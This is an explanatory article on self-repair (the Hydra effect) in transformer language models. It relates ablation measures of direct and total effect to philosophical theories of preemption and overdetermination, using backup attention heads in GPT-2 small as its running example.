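# Self-repair in language models (the Hydra effect): early preemption or partial overdetermination?

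## Ablation, direct effects and self-repair

In self-repair, later parts of a neural language model make up for some of the loss when a researcher disables an earlier part. This mainly concerns mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs by the internal parts that produce them. Researchers in the field normally test whether a part matters by ablation, which means removing the part and seeing how the output changes. If the rest of the network compensates, the output changes little, and the part looks less important than it was.

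In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) then found it in a model with 7 billion parameters. In *The Hydra Effect*, they named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one, and estimated that in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model made up for roughly 70% of what was lost when an earlier part was removed. It is harder to tell what those later parts were doing before the removal, and the right description of the removed part's role depends on the answer.

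### How a transformer adds up a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers therefore either subtract the average logit from each one or compare two tokens using the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a competing token.

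The models in question are transformers. For each position in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the prompt, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every component takes the stream as it finds it, computes a vector of its own and adds that vector in, so the final state is a running sum:

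z = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the encoding of the token, a₁ is the combined output of the heads in layer 1, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP, and L is the number of layers. One consequence, explained in *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), is that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless another component writes something that cancels it.

To get from the sum to a logit, the model compares z with a fixed vector w(t) that belongs to token t:

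logit(t) = z · w(t) / σ

The dot product is large when z points in the direction of w(t). The divisor σ is the final normalisation, a single number that grows with the length of z. If σ stays fixed, the logit is a sum of one term for each component, and each head's term is the amount it adds to the token's score. But σ depends on the whole sum, so changing one term rescales all the others.

Wang and colleagues studied a task they called indirect object identification, which has since become the usual test case for self-repair. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the sensible next word is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task. It lists the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured GPT-2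 small's logit margin for the right name over the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Three late-layer heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position in the prompt and write that name into the stream there. They are the primary heads in this example, the ones an experimenter removes and whose loss other heads make up for. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three on their own set of prompts. A margin of 2.57 changed by only 0.28 because a group of backup heads contributed more.

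### What to put in place of a removed head

The intact run is the model's ordinary computation on a prompt. In an ablated run, the experimenter repeats the computation but overwrites the output of one or more components, and every later component recomputes its output from the altered residual stream. The experimenter must choose what values to write in place of the original output.

The crudest choice is a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results. They pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background. Zeroing the head removes that background along with the information the experimenter meant to remove.

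Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which leaves the background in place. The choice of reference set matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The average therefore keeps the information that the head writes a name at this point, but not that the name is Mary. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of the solution. Mean ablation can also put neurons in a state that they never take on any input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activity of two neurons always falls on a circle, so its mean is the centre of the circle.

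Resample ablation avoids this by inserting the output that the same head gave on some other prompt. McGrath and colleagues think it is probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is a value that the network does produce. The method is noisy because a single replacement can carry irrelevant content, so they ran the network with replacements from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results. Mean ablation instead averages the head's outputs first and then runs the network once, which can give a different result because the network is nonlinear.

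*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two more options, Gaussian noise on the input embeddings and a constant that minimises the model's loss. None of the ablation options is a neutral way to remove a component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated points on a single scale from the component's intact value to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. On that view, two experiments that "remove" the same head may remove quite different amounts of its signal.

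### Direct and total effect

A component can help an answer in two ways. It can write towards the answer's logit itself, or it can supply information that later components use. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with a pair of definitions from causal inference. Let Y be the logit of the answer, Z the output of the component under study, z its value in the intact run and z′ the replacement. Let M stand for all the other components and m for their intact outputs. Then:

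total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z)

To measure the total effect, the experimenter changes the component and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is measured by also freezing all the other components, which means holding them at their intact outputs. The logit is a sum and σ also stays at its intact value, so every other term cancels, and the direct effect is (z′ − z) · w / σ. Under zero ablation this is −z · w / σ, the negative of the head's own term in the sum.

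Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "direct effect" for the term itself, z · w / σ, which is the handier convention. A head that helps the answer has a positive direct effect, and removing the head reduces it to about zero. Computing it also requires no ablation, because one intact run supplies both z and σ. For a logit margin, w(Mary) − w(John) replaces w. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives this version and cautions that such terms need not add up to the effect of a real intervention, since normalisation and the interactions between components can be nonlinear.

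Direct effect misses many important components. Only components at the last position of the prompt write into the stream that produces the next token, so a head acting at an earlier position has no direct effect. In the Mary and John prompt, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The model relies on these heads, though their direct effect on the answer is zero.

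One would therefore expect the total effect of removing a head to be at least as large as its direct effect. Removal takes away the head's own term in the sum, and may also weaken the terms of later components that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues expected this too when they compared the two measures for every layer of their 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts that call for factual recall, such as the sport a named athlete plays. Early layers fitted the expectation, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Across all layers, though, the two measures correlated poorly, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

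The expectation rests on the assumption that removing a component can only weaken later ones, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the residual stream, which carries information past every component as well as through it. Later nonlinear steps combine information from both paths, so the measured effect of one component depends on the state of the others.

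McGrath and colleagues give two toy cases in which the total effect is zero although the direct effect is not. An early component writes x, a later one writes f, and the output is x + f. In the intact run, x equals some input u. The experimenter then removes x by setting it to 0. In the first case, which is erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 both before and after the removal. In the second, f is 0 when x equals u and is u otherwise, so the output is u both before and after. The later component is active in the intact run in the first case, but in the second it becomes active only after the removal.

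### The definition of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda turned the gap between the two effects into a measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit from the intact run to the ablated run, and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. In the paper's worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Removing the head brings that effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. The logit would also fall by 0.5 if nothing later in the network responded, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the network have restored three fifths of what the head contributed.

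Self-repair can be negative. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda prefer to call this downstream breakage, where the later components depended on the head and did worse without it. This is the outcome that was originally expected. Self-repair can also exceed the direct effect, in which case the model does better on that token without the head.

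Self-repair in this sense is what is left of the change in the logit after subtracting the ablated head's own part. Rushing and Nanda split it into the changes in direct effect of all later heads, the changes in direct effect of all later MLP layers, and a leftover that they attribute to the final normalisation. Each piece is a difference between the intact and ablated runs. If a single later head produces a repair of 0.3, its contribution may have gone from 0 to 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7, or from −0.5 to −0.2. In the last case, the head worked against the answer in both runs, but less so after the ablation. The recruited contribution, the extra amount that appears only after the ablation, is 0.3 in all three cases. The formula for self-repair leaves out the intact contribution, which is what the head was already adding in the ordinary run and which differs in each case.

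In their discussion, Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect is irrelevant if the network repairs its loss perfectly, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues had closed their paper with much the same problem. When a layer contributes to an output in the intact run, but other parts would have compensated for its removal, they asked whether the layer or those other parts are responsible. They left this open, and suggested that the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern set out in a 2016 book, might be a useful way to approach it. Theories of actual causality concern what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, and they have to account for cases where something else would have brought about the same outcome anyway.

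Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, have since taken up the suggestion. They borrow Halpern's idea of a witness, a variable that the analyst holds at its actual value while changing the candidate cause. On the Mary and John task, they first scored heads by how much the margin fell when those heads alone took their outputs from another prompt. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14. When the scoring also held various later heads at their intact outputs, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. They wanted this reversal, but the backups' initial score of 0.74 is harder to explain. They describe the backups as active only once the primary heads are gone, and replacing the output of a head that was idle in the intact run should not reduce the margin.

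## Early preemption and overdetermination

If a backup head does nothing until the primary head is removed, self-repair is a case of early preemption, in which one process produces the outcome and stops a backup process that would otherwise have produced it. If the backup head was already writing the answer in the intact run, self-repair is closer to overdetermination, in which two processes run to completion and either alone would have been enough. Both terms come from the philosophy of causation, where such cases are a problem for the most obvious account of what a cause is.

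### The but-for test

On that account, something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and ablation is the same test applied to a network.

The test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, borrow an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Two fires are advancing on a house, and fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. The house would have burned down without fire A, yet most people, and many juries, would call fire A the actual cause.

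The philosopher David Lewis developed the but-for idea into a full theory in "Causation" (1973) and returned to its problem cases in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). There he calls two events redundant causes of an outcome if all three occur, the outcome would still have occurred with either event alone, and it would not have occurred without at least one of them. He divides these cases by whether the two events are on a par. In preemption, one event causes the outcome and the other is only a backup. In overdetermination, the events have an equal claim to being causes, as when shots from a firing squad all hit the heart at once, so a theory must count all of them as causes or none.

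### Two small models

Three on/off variables are enough to show the difference. P is 1 if the primary head writes the answer, B is 1 if the backup head writes it, and O is 1 if the network gives the answer. Either head is enough, so O = max(P, B), and P is 1 in the intact run. The two models differ only in what sets B:

early preemption: B = 1 − P

overdetermination: B = 1

| What the experimenter does | Early preemption (P, B, O) | Overdetermination (P, B, O) |
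|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact run) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Removes the primary head | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Removes the primary head, freezes the backup head | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Removes both heads | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In both models, the answer survives removal of the primary head, so it has no but-for dependence on that head. Removal also leaves the two networks in the same state, with the primary head silent and the backup head writing, so an experimenter could not tell from the ablated run alone which model was right. The models differ in the intact run, and also when the experimenter removes the primary head while holding the backup head at its output from the intact run.

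### Chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 theory already addressed early preemption. Under this theory, an event causes an outcome if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. The outcome does not have to depend on the event that starts the chain.

The causal chain needs an intermediate variable between P and O. Let D be the arrival of the primary head's signal at the output, with D = P and O = max(D, B). D depends on P, because a head that writes nothing sends no signal. O depends on D, because if the head writes its signal but the signal never reaches the output, the backup head stays inactive (it responds to P, which is still 1) and O is 0. The primary head is therefore a cause, through the chain from P to D to O.

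This depends on how one imagines D being absent. One could reason that if the signal had not arrived, the head can't have written it, so the backup head would have fired and O would still be 1. Lewis calls this backtracking and rules it out. Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, adopts a rule from Tim Maudlin that also excludes it. Under this rule, one changes the world at the time of the event just enough to remove the event, then lets the laws run forward. Interpretability researchers follow the same rule whenever they overwrite an activation partway through a run, since everything the network computed earlier stays the same.

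In Lewis's diagrams, the main process gives off a branch that shuts down the backup process, and the two routes merge further along. The link also has to come between the branch and the merger. An event before the branch is too early, because removing it would also release the backup. An event after the merger is too late, because the backup route would have produced it as well. Preemption is early when there is a gap between these two points.

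In overdetermination, no chain of dependence runs from either head to the answer. Removing D leaves B at 1, so O stays at 1, and no intermediate link supplies the missing dependence. Lewis's original theory therefore counts neither head as a cause. This did not trouble him much, and for years he treated such cases as "spoils to the victor", to be settled by whichever theory did best on the clear ones. The larger event made up of both heads' writing is still a cause, since the answer disappears if both heads are removed.

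By 1986 Lewis thought he had been too quick. The philosopher Martin Bunzl had pointed out that many supposed cases of overdetermination contain an intermediate event that needs both redundant causes. One of Lewis's examples is a sluggish neuron that fires only when two signals reach it together. Each signal is a cause of the firing, and also of the outcome if the outcome depends on the firing. The activation of a late MLP neuron would be such an event if it occurred only when two heads had both written "Mary". But the answer would still not depend on the neuron if the two heads' own terms stayed in the sum and either was enough to produce the answer.

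### Freezing the backup at its actual value

Halpern and Pearl gave up the chain and looked for dependence under a contingency, a supposition that certain other variables take certain values. If we suppose that firefighters arrive after fire A reaches the house but before fire B does, whether the house burns depends on fire A. But it also depends on fire B if we suppose that nobody started fire A, even though fire B never reached the house in time to burn it. They therefore wanted to allow only contingencies that don't change the active causal process.

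Their definition applies to models written as equations, like the two above. An equation works like an assignment in a program: setting P to 0 overrides P's own equation, and the others then recompute B and O. In the version of 2005, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
2. (a) For some set W of other variables and some values w, the outcome fails if X changes while W stays at w. (b) With X back at x, the outcome occurs even if only part of W is at w, and even if any of the remaining variables are frozen at their actual values.
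3. No smaller part of X meets the other conditions.

The values w can differ from the actual ones. In the overdetermination model, B was 1, but the analyst can set it to 0. The answer then depends on P, and when P is restored to 1, the answer occurs whatever the value of B. The primary head is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the backup head. In the early preemption model, B was actually 0, and the primary head passes the same two checks, so it is a cause there too.

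Ten years later, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the rule so that W may take only its actual values. Condition 2(b) then holds automatically, so the new definition omits it. The third row of the table applies this test. In early preemption, removing the primary head while the backup head is frozen in its silent state eliminates the answer, so the primary head is a cause. In overdetermination, the backup head is frozen on, so the answer survives and the primary head is not a cause by itself. Removing both heads eliminates the answer but removing either one alone does not, so the pair is the cause and each head is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes, and he proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the older ones.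 The converse is false, which matters below for heads that contribute only a little.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure as an idle backup head. A bank rejects every woman who applies for a loan and checks the credit scores of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway, so her gender fails the but-for test. But she never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender therefore caused the rejection, not her credit score, which the bank never checked.

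The verdict from freezing relies on a state in which P and B are both 0, but the equations of the early preemption model never produce that state, because B is 1 whenever P is 0. Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) raises this objection against the modified definition. The objection also applies to transformers, where removing a primary head while freezing its backups can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Researchers have the same worry about ablation itself.

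Wright's own account doesn't use contingencies. Under his NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The primary head passes in both models because its writing is sufficient for the answer by itself, which makes it a necessary element of the set containing only that condition. The backup head passes in the overdetermination model for the same reason.

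Wright's test has trouble with a backup that never fired. Let R be 1 if the backup head has everything it needs to write the answer, so that B = R × (1 − P) in the early preemption model. If R = 1, the answer is certain, because one of the two heads writes it. R = 1 is therefore sufficient by itself, and the test appears to count the backup head's readiness as a cause. Lewis mentions this as the standing problem for theories that define causes by sufficient conditions. The 2005 definition avoids it through condition 2(b). The answer depends on R only if P is set to 0, and holding B at its actual value of 0 then removes the answer even when R = 1. Wright's test can exclude R if the sufficient set has to include every step of the backup process, including the firing that never took place. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) develops a formal definition along Wright's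 lines and gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

### Late preemption

In late preemption, nothing stops the backup process until the outcome has occurred. In the standard case, which Halpern takes from L. A. Paul and Ned Hall's 2013 book *Causation*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim is perfect too, and his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

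Here no chain of dependence links Suzy's throw to the shattering, because Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle if Suzy's had vanished at any point in its flight. Halpern's test still counts Suzy's throw as a cause, provided that the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, and holding that fact fixed makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

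Lewis argues that it is too strict to count a later shattering as a different event, which would make the actual one depend on Suzy's throw. Suppose a ninth soldier in the firing squad held his fire. A ninth bullet would have slightly changed the manner of the death, so if every slight difference makes a different death, the soldier who did not shoot caused the death as much as those who did. Hall adds that a cause need not make any difference to the time or manner of the outcome. He imagines Billy throwing a Smart Rock, whose onboard computer would have made it break the bottle in exactly the same way and at the same moment had Suzy's throw been even slightly off. Her throw still broke the bottle. Similarly, even if backup heads restored the logit margin exactly, that would not show that the primary head had contributed nothing before it was ablated.

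In other respects late preemption has no obvious counterpart in a single prediction, because it requires an outcome that a backup could still cause later if the first cause were absent. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have been standing when Billy's rock arrived. A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order and reads the final sum once, after the last layer. A term that a head adds in layer 9 counts exactly as much as an equal term from layer 11, so writing earlier gives the primary head no advantage. A backup head that writes the answer before the final reading contributes to the sum, and anything written after it would have missed it even without the primary head. The same is true inside the network, where a head in layer 10 reads the residual stream once and so, in every run, misses whatever layer 11 writes.

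Something like late preemption could occur across several generated tokens. A model that has already printed "Mary" may not print the name again a few words later, though it otherwise might have. The outcome here is a text that contains the name, which could have occurred later, and its earlier occurrence stops the backup process. Self-repair experiments usually score a single next token, so this case does not arise in them.

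### Where the chain runs in a transformer

Early preemption has a counterpart in self-repair, and Lewis's intermediate event, which must be neither too early nor too late, has a definite location. Suppose a primary head is in layer 9 and its backup head is in layer 10. The primary head writes its output vector to the residual stream, the backup head reads the stream and stays quiet, and the stream carries the vector to the output. Removing the vector as the primary head writes it is too early, because that changes what the backup head reads. The presence of the answer in the final sum is too late, because the backup head would have put it there anyway. The intermediate event is the arrival of the primary head's vector at the output, which would not happen without that head. If the experimenter subtracts the vector from the stream after the last backup head has read it, the backup heads behave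 as they did in the intact run and the answer loses the primary head's term.

A transformer always has such a gap, because the output reads the residual stream only after every head has read it. Subtracting the head's vector at the end gives the same final sum as removing it at the source and freezing everything later. If σ, the final normalisation, stays at its intact value, both procedures measure the direct effect. Lewis's chain and Halpern's freezing test therefore agree about a primary head when the frozen set is everything after it. Under both, the head is a cause if the answer fails when its vector is removed and the backups stay at their intact outputs. If the backups were already contributing enough to give the answer without the head, the answer does not depend on the head's vector at the end, and the last link of Lewis's chain fails.

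One might object that the "arrival" of the primary head's vector is not a real event, because the stream holds only a sum in which that vector has no separate existence. The objection has more force against structural equations than against Lewis. Halpern and Pearl point out that their approach requires the modeller to choose the variables beforehand, whereas philosophers can introduce intermediate events as they need them. A model with one variable per head has no variable for the arrival, so the analyst has to split the head's output into copies, one for each later component that reads it. This split does not change the network's computation, but the choice of variables does affect the verdicts, as Halpern and Pearl accept. If the variables were whole layers, a primary head and a backup head in the same layer would merge, and one could not ask which preempted the other.

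Hall draws a more radical conclusion from cases like these. He thinks that "cause" covers two different relations, dependence and production. An effect depends on an event if it would not have happened without that event. An event produces an effect if it helps bring the effect about through a connected process. In early preemption, the primary head produces the answer although the answer does not depend on it. In what Hall calls double prevention, there is dependence without production. Billy, now a fighter pilot, shoots down an enemy who would have shot down Suzy's bomber. Her bombing depends on his action, though no physical process connects the two. Similarly, a head that kept a later head from writing against the answer would have a total effect on the answer but no direct effect. Total effect is a fair measure of dependence, and direct effect is closer to production. On Hall's distinction,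 then, strong self-repair is production without dependence, and the difference between the two measurements need not be a contradiction.

### Partial overdetermination

The classic cases are all-or-nothing, whereas attention heads contribute by degrees. Lewis described something close to a graded case, a neuron that fires feebly on one signal and vigorously on two. If the vigorous firing is a different event from the feeble one, each signal is an ordinary but-for cause of it. If it is a stronger version of the same event, the signals are redundant. Lewis thought there might be no right answer as to whether the two firings are the same event, because people do not settle in advance how different an event can be and still count as the same one.

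For a network, one can at least write down the quantities. Let p be the primary head's direct effect on the logit margin, i the backup head's intact contribution, r its recruited contribution and b everything else. With σ fixed and no other component responding, the margins are:

intact run: b + p + i

primary head removed: b + i + r

primary head removed, backup head frozen: b + i

both removed: b

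The network counts as giving the answer when the margin is above some threshold τ. In the Mary and John task, the natural threshold is 0, where the two names are equally probable. In the classic cases, b must be at or below τ, so that the answer needs at least one of the heads. Early preemption then means that i = 0 while b + p and b + r are both above τ. Overdetermination means that r = 0 while b + p and b + i are both above τ. Partial overdetermination lies between them: i and r are both positive, and the network still gives the answer without the primary head. In the intact network, the backup head already supplies a share i/(i + r) of what it would supply without the primary head. This share is 0 in early preemption and 1 in full overdetermination. If the backup head's contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after the ablation, for example, the share is 4/7.

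The survival condition matters because, if the margin falls below τ when the primary head is removed, the answer did depend on that head, and the case is ordinary but-for causation however much the backup head restored. The share also makes no sense for a backup head with a negative i, which was working against the answer in the intact run. Summing i over a group of backup heads before examining each one can make the group look inactive, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

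Suppose that b = 0, p = 2, i = 0.5 and r = 1.5. The intact margin is 2.5. Removing the primary head lowers it only to 2, or to 0.5 if the backup head is frozen. If τ = 0, the answer is unchanged even with the backup head frozen, and the two heads are joint causes under the modified definition. If τ = 1, a margin of 0.5 is too low, so the primary head is a cause by itself. Although the backup head supplied a fifth of the intact margin, it is then not part of any cause, because the smaller set without it already meets the definition.

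Dyrkolbotn finds the same oddity in a poisoning case. Julie gives Bob a full dose, which is enough to kill him, and Jane gives him half a dose. On the 2005 definition Jane is a cause of his death, but on the modified definition and the NESS test only Julie is. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, however, Jane becomes part of a cause under the modified definition, although both women gave the same doses as before. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for this difference and proposes to treat anything that made a causal contribution as a cause.

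The point about alternatives applies to ablation because the replacement value determines what the primary head "could have done instead". In the numerical example with τ = 1, suppose that a mild ablation reduces the primary head's term from 2 to 0.8. The margin with the backup head frozen is then 1.3, and the answer survives. Only changing both heads, which lowers the margin to 0.8, removes the answer. The backup head is now part of the cause, even though the intact run is the same and only the replacement value has changed.

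Using the exact margin as the outcome, to avoid thresholds, brings back the problem of Lewis's soldier who held his fire. Most components of a transformer shift the margin slightly, so every one of them would be a cause of its being exactly 2.5. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified definition to the input features of neural networks, not their internal parts, and it also uses a coarser outcome, either a threshold on the output or an interval around its actual value. In the numerical example, an interval of 1 on either side of the intact margin gives the same verdicts as τ = 1, and a wide enough interval would make neither head a cause. The paper's search for causes and for the variables to freeze handled models of up to 28 variables within three minutes each. An exhaustive search over the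 144 heads of GPT-2 small is infeasible, so in practice researchers have to choose which heads to freeze. Urbaniak and colleagues respond to such problems by replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score averaged over many choices of what to freeze.

Averages over prompts can also be ambiguous. A mean share of one quarter could come from a backup head that supplies a quarter of its eventual contribution early on every prompt, or from one that is fully active on a quarter of the prompts and inactive on the rest. In the second case, no prompt involves partial overdetermination.

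Under Dyrkolbotn's general principle, a theory should treat a candidate as a cause unless the actual value of some variable shows that something blocked it. For Billy, that variable is whether his rock hit the bottle. For a backup head, the natural choice is its own contribution in the intact run. A large recruited contribution is not enough to show preemption, because r can be large whether or not i is zero. Whether a contribution counts as zero also depends on the reference point. A head may write a constant amount towards any name on every prompt, in which case its direct effect is positive but its contribution relative to its average output is zero. Anyone who claims that a primary head preempted its backups has to specify which of these two measures was zero for the backups.

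## Measurements that tell the cases apart

Removing the primary head does not reveal what its backup was doing in the intact run. In the two toy cases of McGrath and colleagues, the output x + f is the same with and without the early component. With u for the input, x for what the early component writes (normally u) and f for what the later one adds, the two rules are:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

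The self-repair equation is simplified, but it shows what a backup needs. The later component must have its own access to u, because if it could read only x, it couldn't restore u once x was gone. Attention heads have this access. In the Mary and John prompt, the names remain at earlier positions, where a later head can look them up again. The equation is less realistic about partial damage. If the experimenter only halves x, f still switches to u and the output rises to 1.5u. A smoother rule, f = u − x, would give the same result under complete removal. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input.

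### Four cases in numbers

Neither equation covers overdetermination or a backup that already contributes a little, so it helps to compare four cases. In each, a primary component adds 2 to the logit margin, one later component may also contribute, and nothing else does. Removing a component sets its contribution to 0.

- In early preemption, the later component writes 0 in the intact run and 2 once the primary is gone.
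- In overdetermination, it writes 2 in every run, but the output cannot exceed 2.
- In erasure, it writes −0.7 times whatever the primary writes, which is −1.4 in the intact run. The factor comes from an example in Rushing and Nanda.
- In partial overdetermination, it writes 0.5 in the intact run and 2 once the primary is gone.

The table gives the drop in output relative to the intact run. A negative drop is a rise.

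| Case | Intact output | Remove the primary | Remove the other | Remove both | Remove the primary, freeze the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overdetermination | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Partial overdetermination | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Removing the primary, the backup, or both has effects of 0, 0 and 2, whether the case is early preemption or overdetermination. With two components these are the only possible removals, so removals alone can't tell the cases apart. Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, on the grounds that the active primary triggers some mechanism that nullifies the backup's marginal effect. But the backup's marginal effect is also zero in overdetermination. Favouring preemption requires evidence that the backup wrote nothing until the primary was removed.

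Freezing tells the cases apart here, as it does in the on/off models, with a drop of 2 in one case and 0 in the other. Reading the backup's own term from the intact run also tells them apart and requires no intervention.

Another option is to copy the backup's intact output into a run on an altered prompt, where the model would otherwise not give the answer. This is denoising, one of the two main forms of activation patching that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They suggest thinking of backup heads as an OR gate, in which either input is enough, so denoising either one restores the answer. But they also describe backup heads as not normally doing the task and starting to do it when other components fail. Copying the backup's output should restore the answer if both inputs were on in the intact run, as in the OR gate, but not if the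 backup was idle, because its intact output would then contain nothing useful.

The freezing column does less for the other cases. It is 2 for early preemption, erasure and partial overdetermination alike, because it is simply the primary's direct effect. Gong and colleagues use a difference instead. With m for the margin, they define the repair that a component u carries after the removal of a set S of primary heads as:

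repair(u | S) = m(S removed) − m(S removed, u frozen)

The next table compares this score with the later component's own term.

| Case | Term in the intact run | Term after removing the primary | Repair score from freezing | Joint drop minus the two single drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overdetermination | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Erasure | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Partial overdetermination | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

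The repair score is the recruited contribution. An eraser scores nearly as high as a partial backup, although it never wrote towards the answer, and only its intact term distinguishes the two. The last column gives the cross-interaction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' term for the change in one component's effect once the other is gone. It is positive in every case, so it shows that the two components interact but not how.

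For erasure, Rushing and Nanda also require that the later component respond to the earlier one. A third component further upstream could instead cause both the positive and the negative term. Removing the primary would then leave the −1.4 in place, and the output would fall by 2 instead of 0.6.

### Earlier heads cannot back up later ones

In the textbook cases, the two causes could usually swap roles. If Billy had thrown first, Suzy's rock could have been the backup. Heads in different layers of a transformer can't swap roles this way because the layers run in a fixed order. When an experimenter removes a head in layer 10, the heads in layer 9 have already written their outputs. McGrath and colleagues relied on this when they recorded each layer's own term before and after an ablation, since the terms of all layers upstream of the ablated one had to stay the same.

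The row for partial overdetermination shows that ignoring the order is misleading. Removing either component lowers the total by 0.5, so a ranking by single removals would rank them equally, though the primary wrote four times as much in the intact run. Removing the backup removes the 0.5 it was writing. Removing the primary removes 2, but the backup then adds 1.5.

Removing a late backup on its own is a reasonable way to measure its contribution in the intact model, provided that nothing after it responds and the outcome has no ceiling. But later heads and MLP layers may react to the removal, and in the overdetermination case the ceiling makes the drop 0 even though the backup was writing 2.

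Heads in the same layer can't back each other up either, since they read the residual stream at the same point. L9H0, a backup name mover in GPT-2 small, is in the same layer as L9H9, the name mover that scores highest under denoising, so removing L9H9 cannot change what L9H0 writes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L9H0 had about the same effect on the margin whether or not the name movers were present.

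### The verdict depends on the outcome

The example is a case of overdetermination only because its output is capped. Without the cap, the two components would produce a margin of 4, removing either would reduce it by 2, and each would be an ordinary but-for cause of the size of the margin. Logits add up in this way, apart from the final normalisation. Mueller gives this as a reason why, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, each usually makes a measurable difference.

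Full overdetermination therefore needs a ceiling or a threshold. In Mueller's example, the ceiling is inside the network. Two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation nearly to its maximum, so the second adds little to the effect of the first. The experimenter can also introduce a ceiling or threshold by choosing an outcome that has one, such as whether the correct token ranks first.

In the partial case, removing the primary with the backup frozen cuts the margin by 80%, but the correct name still ranks first. Its probability falls from about 12 times that of the wrong name to 1.6 times. From the same numbers, one researcher could report that the answer did not depend on the primary, and another that most of its margin did.

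Measuring effects in probability causes a subtler problem. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the margin, with no cap, and neither responds to the other. If only two names are possible, the correct name has a probability of 98% in the intact run, 88% after one head is removed and 50% after both are. The first removal lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and the second by 38. On this measure, the heads look like partial backups for each other, but the two drops differ only because the slope of the softmax function changes.

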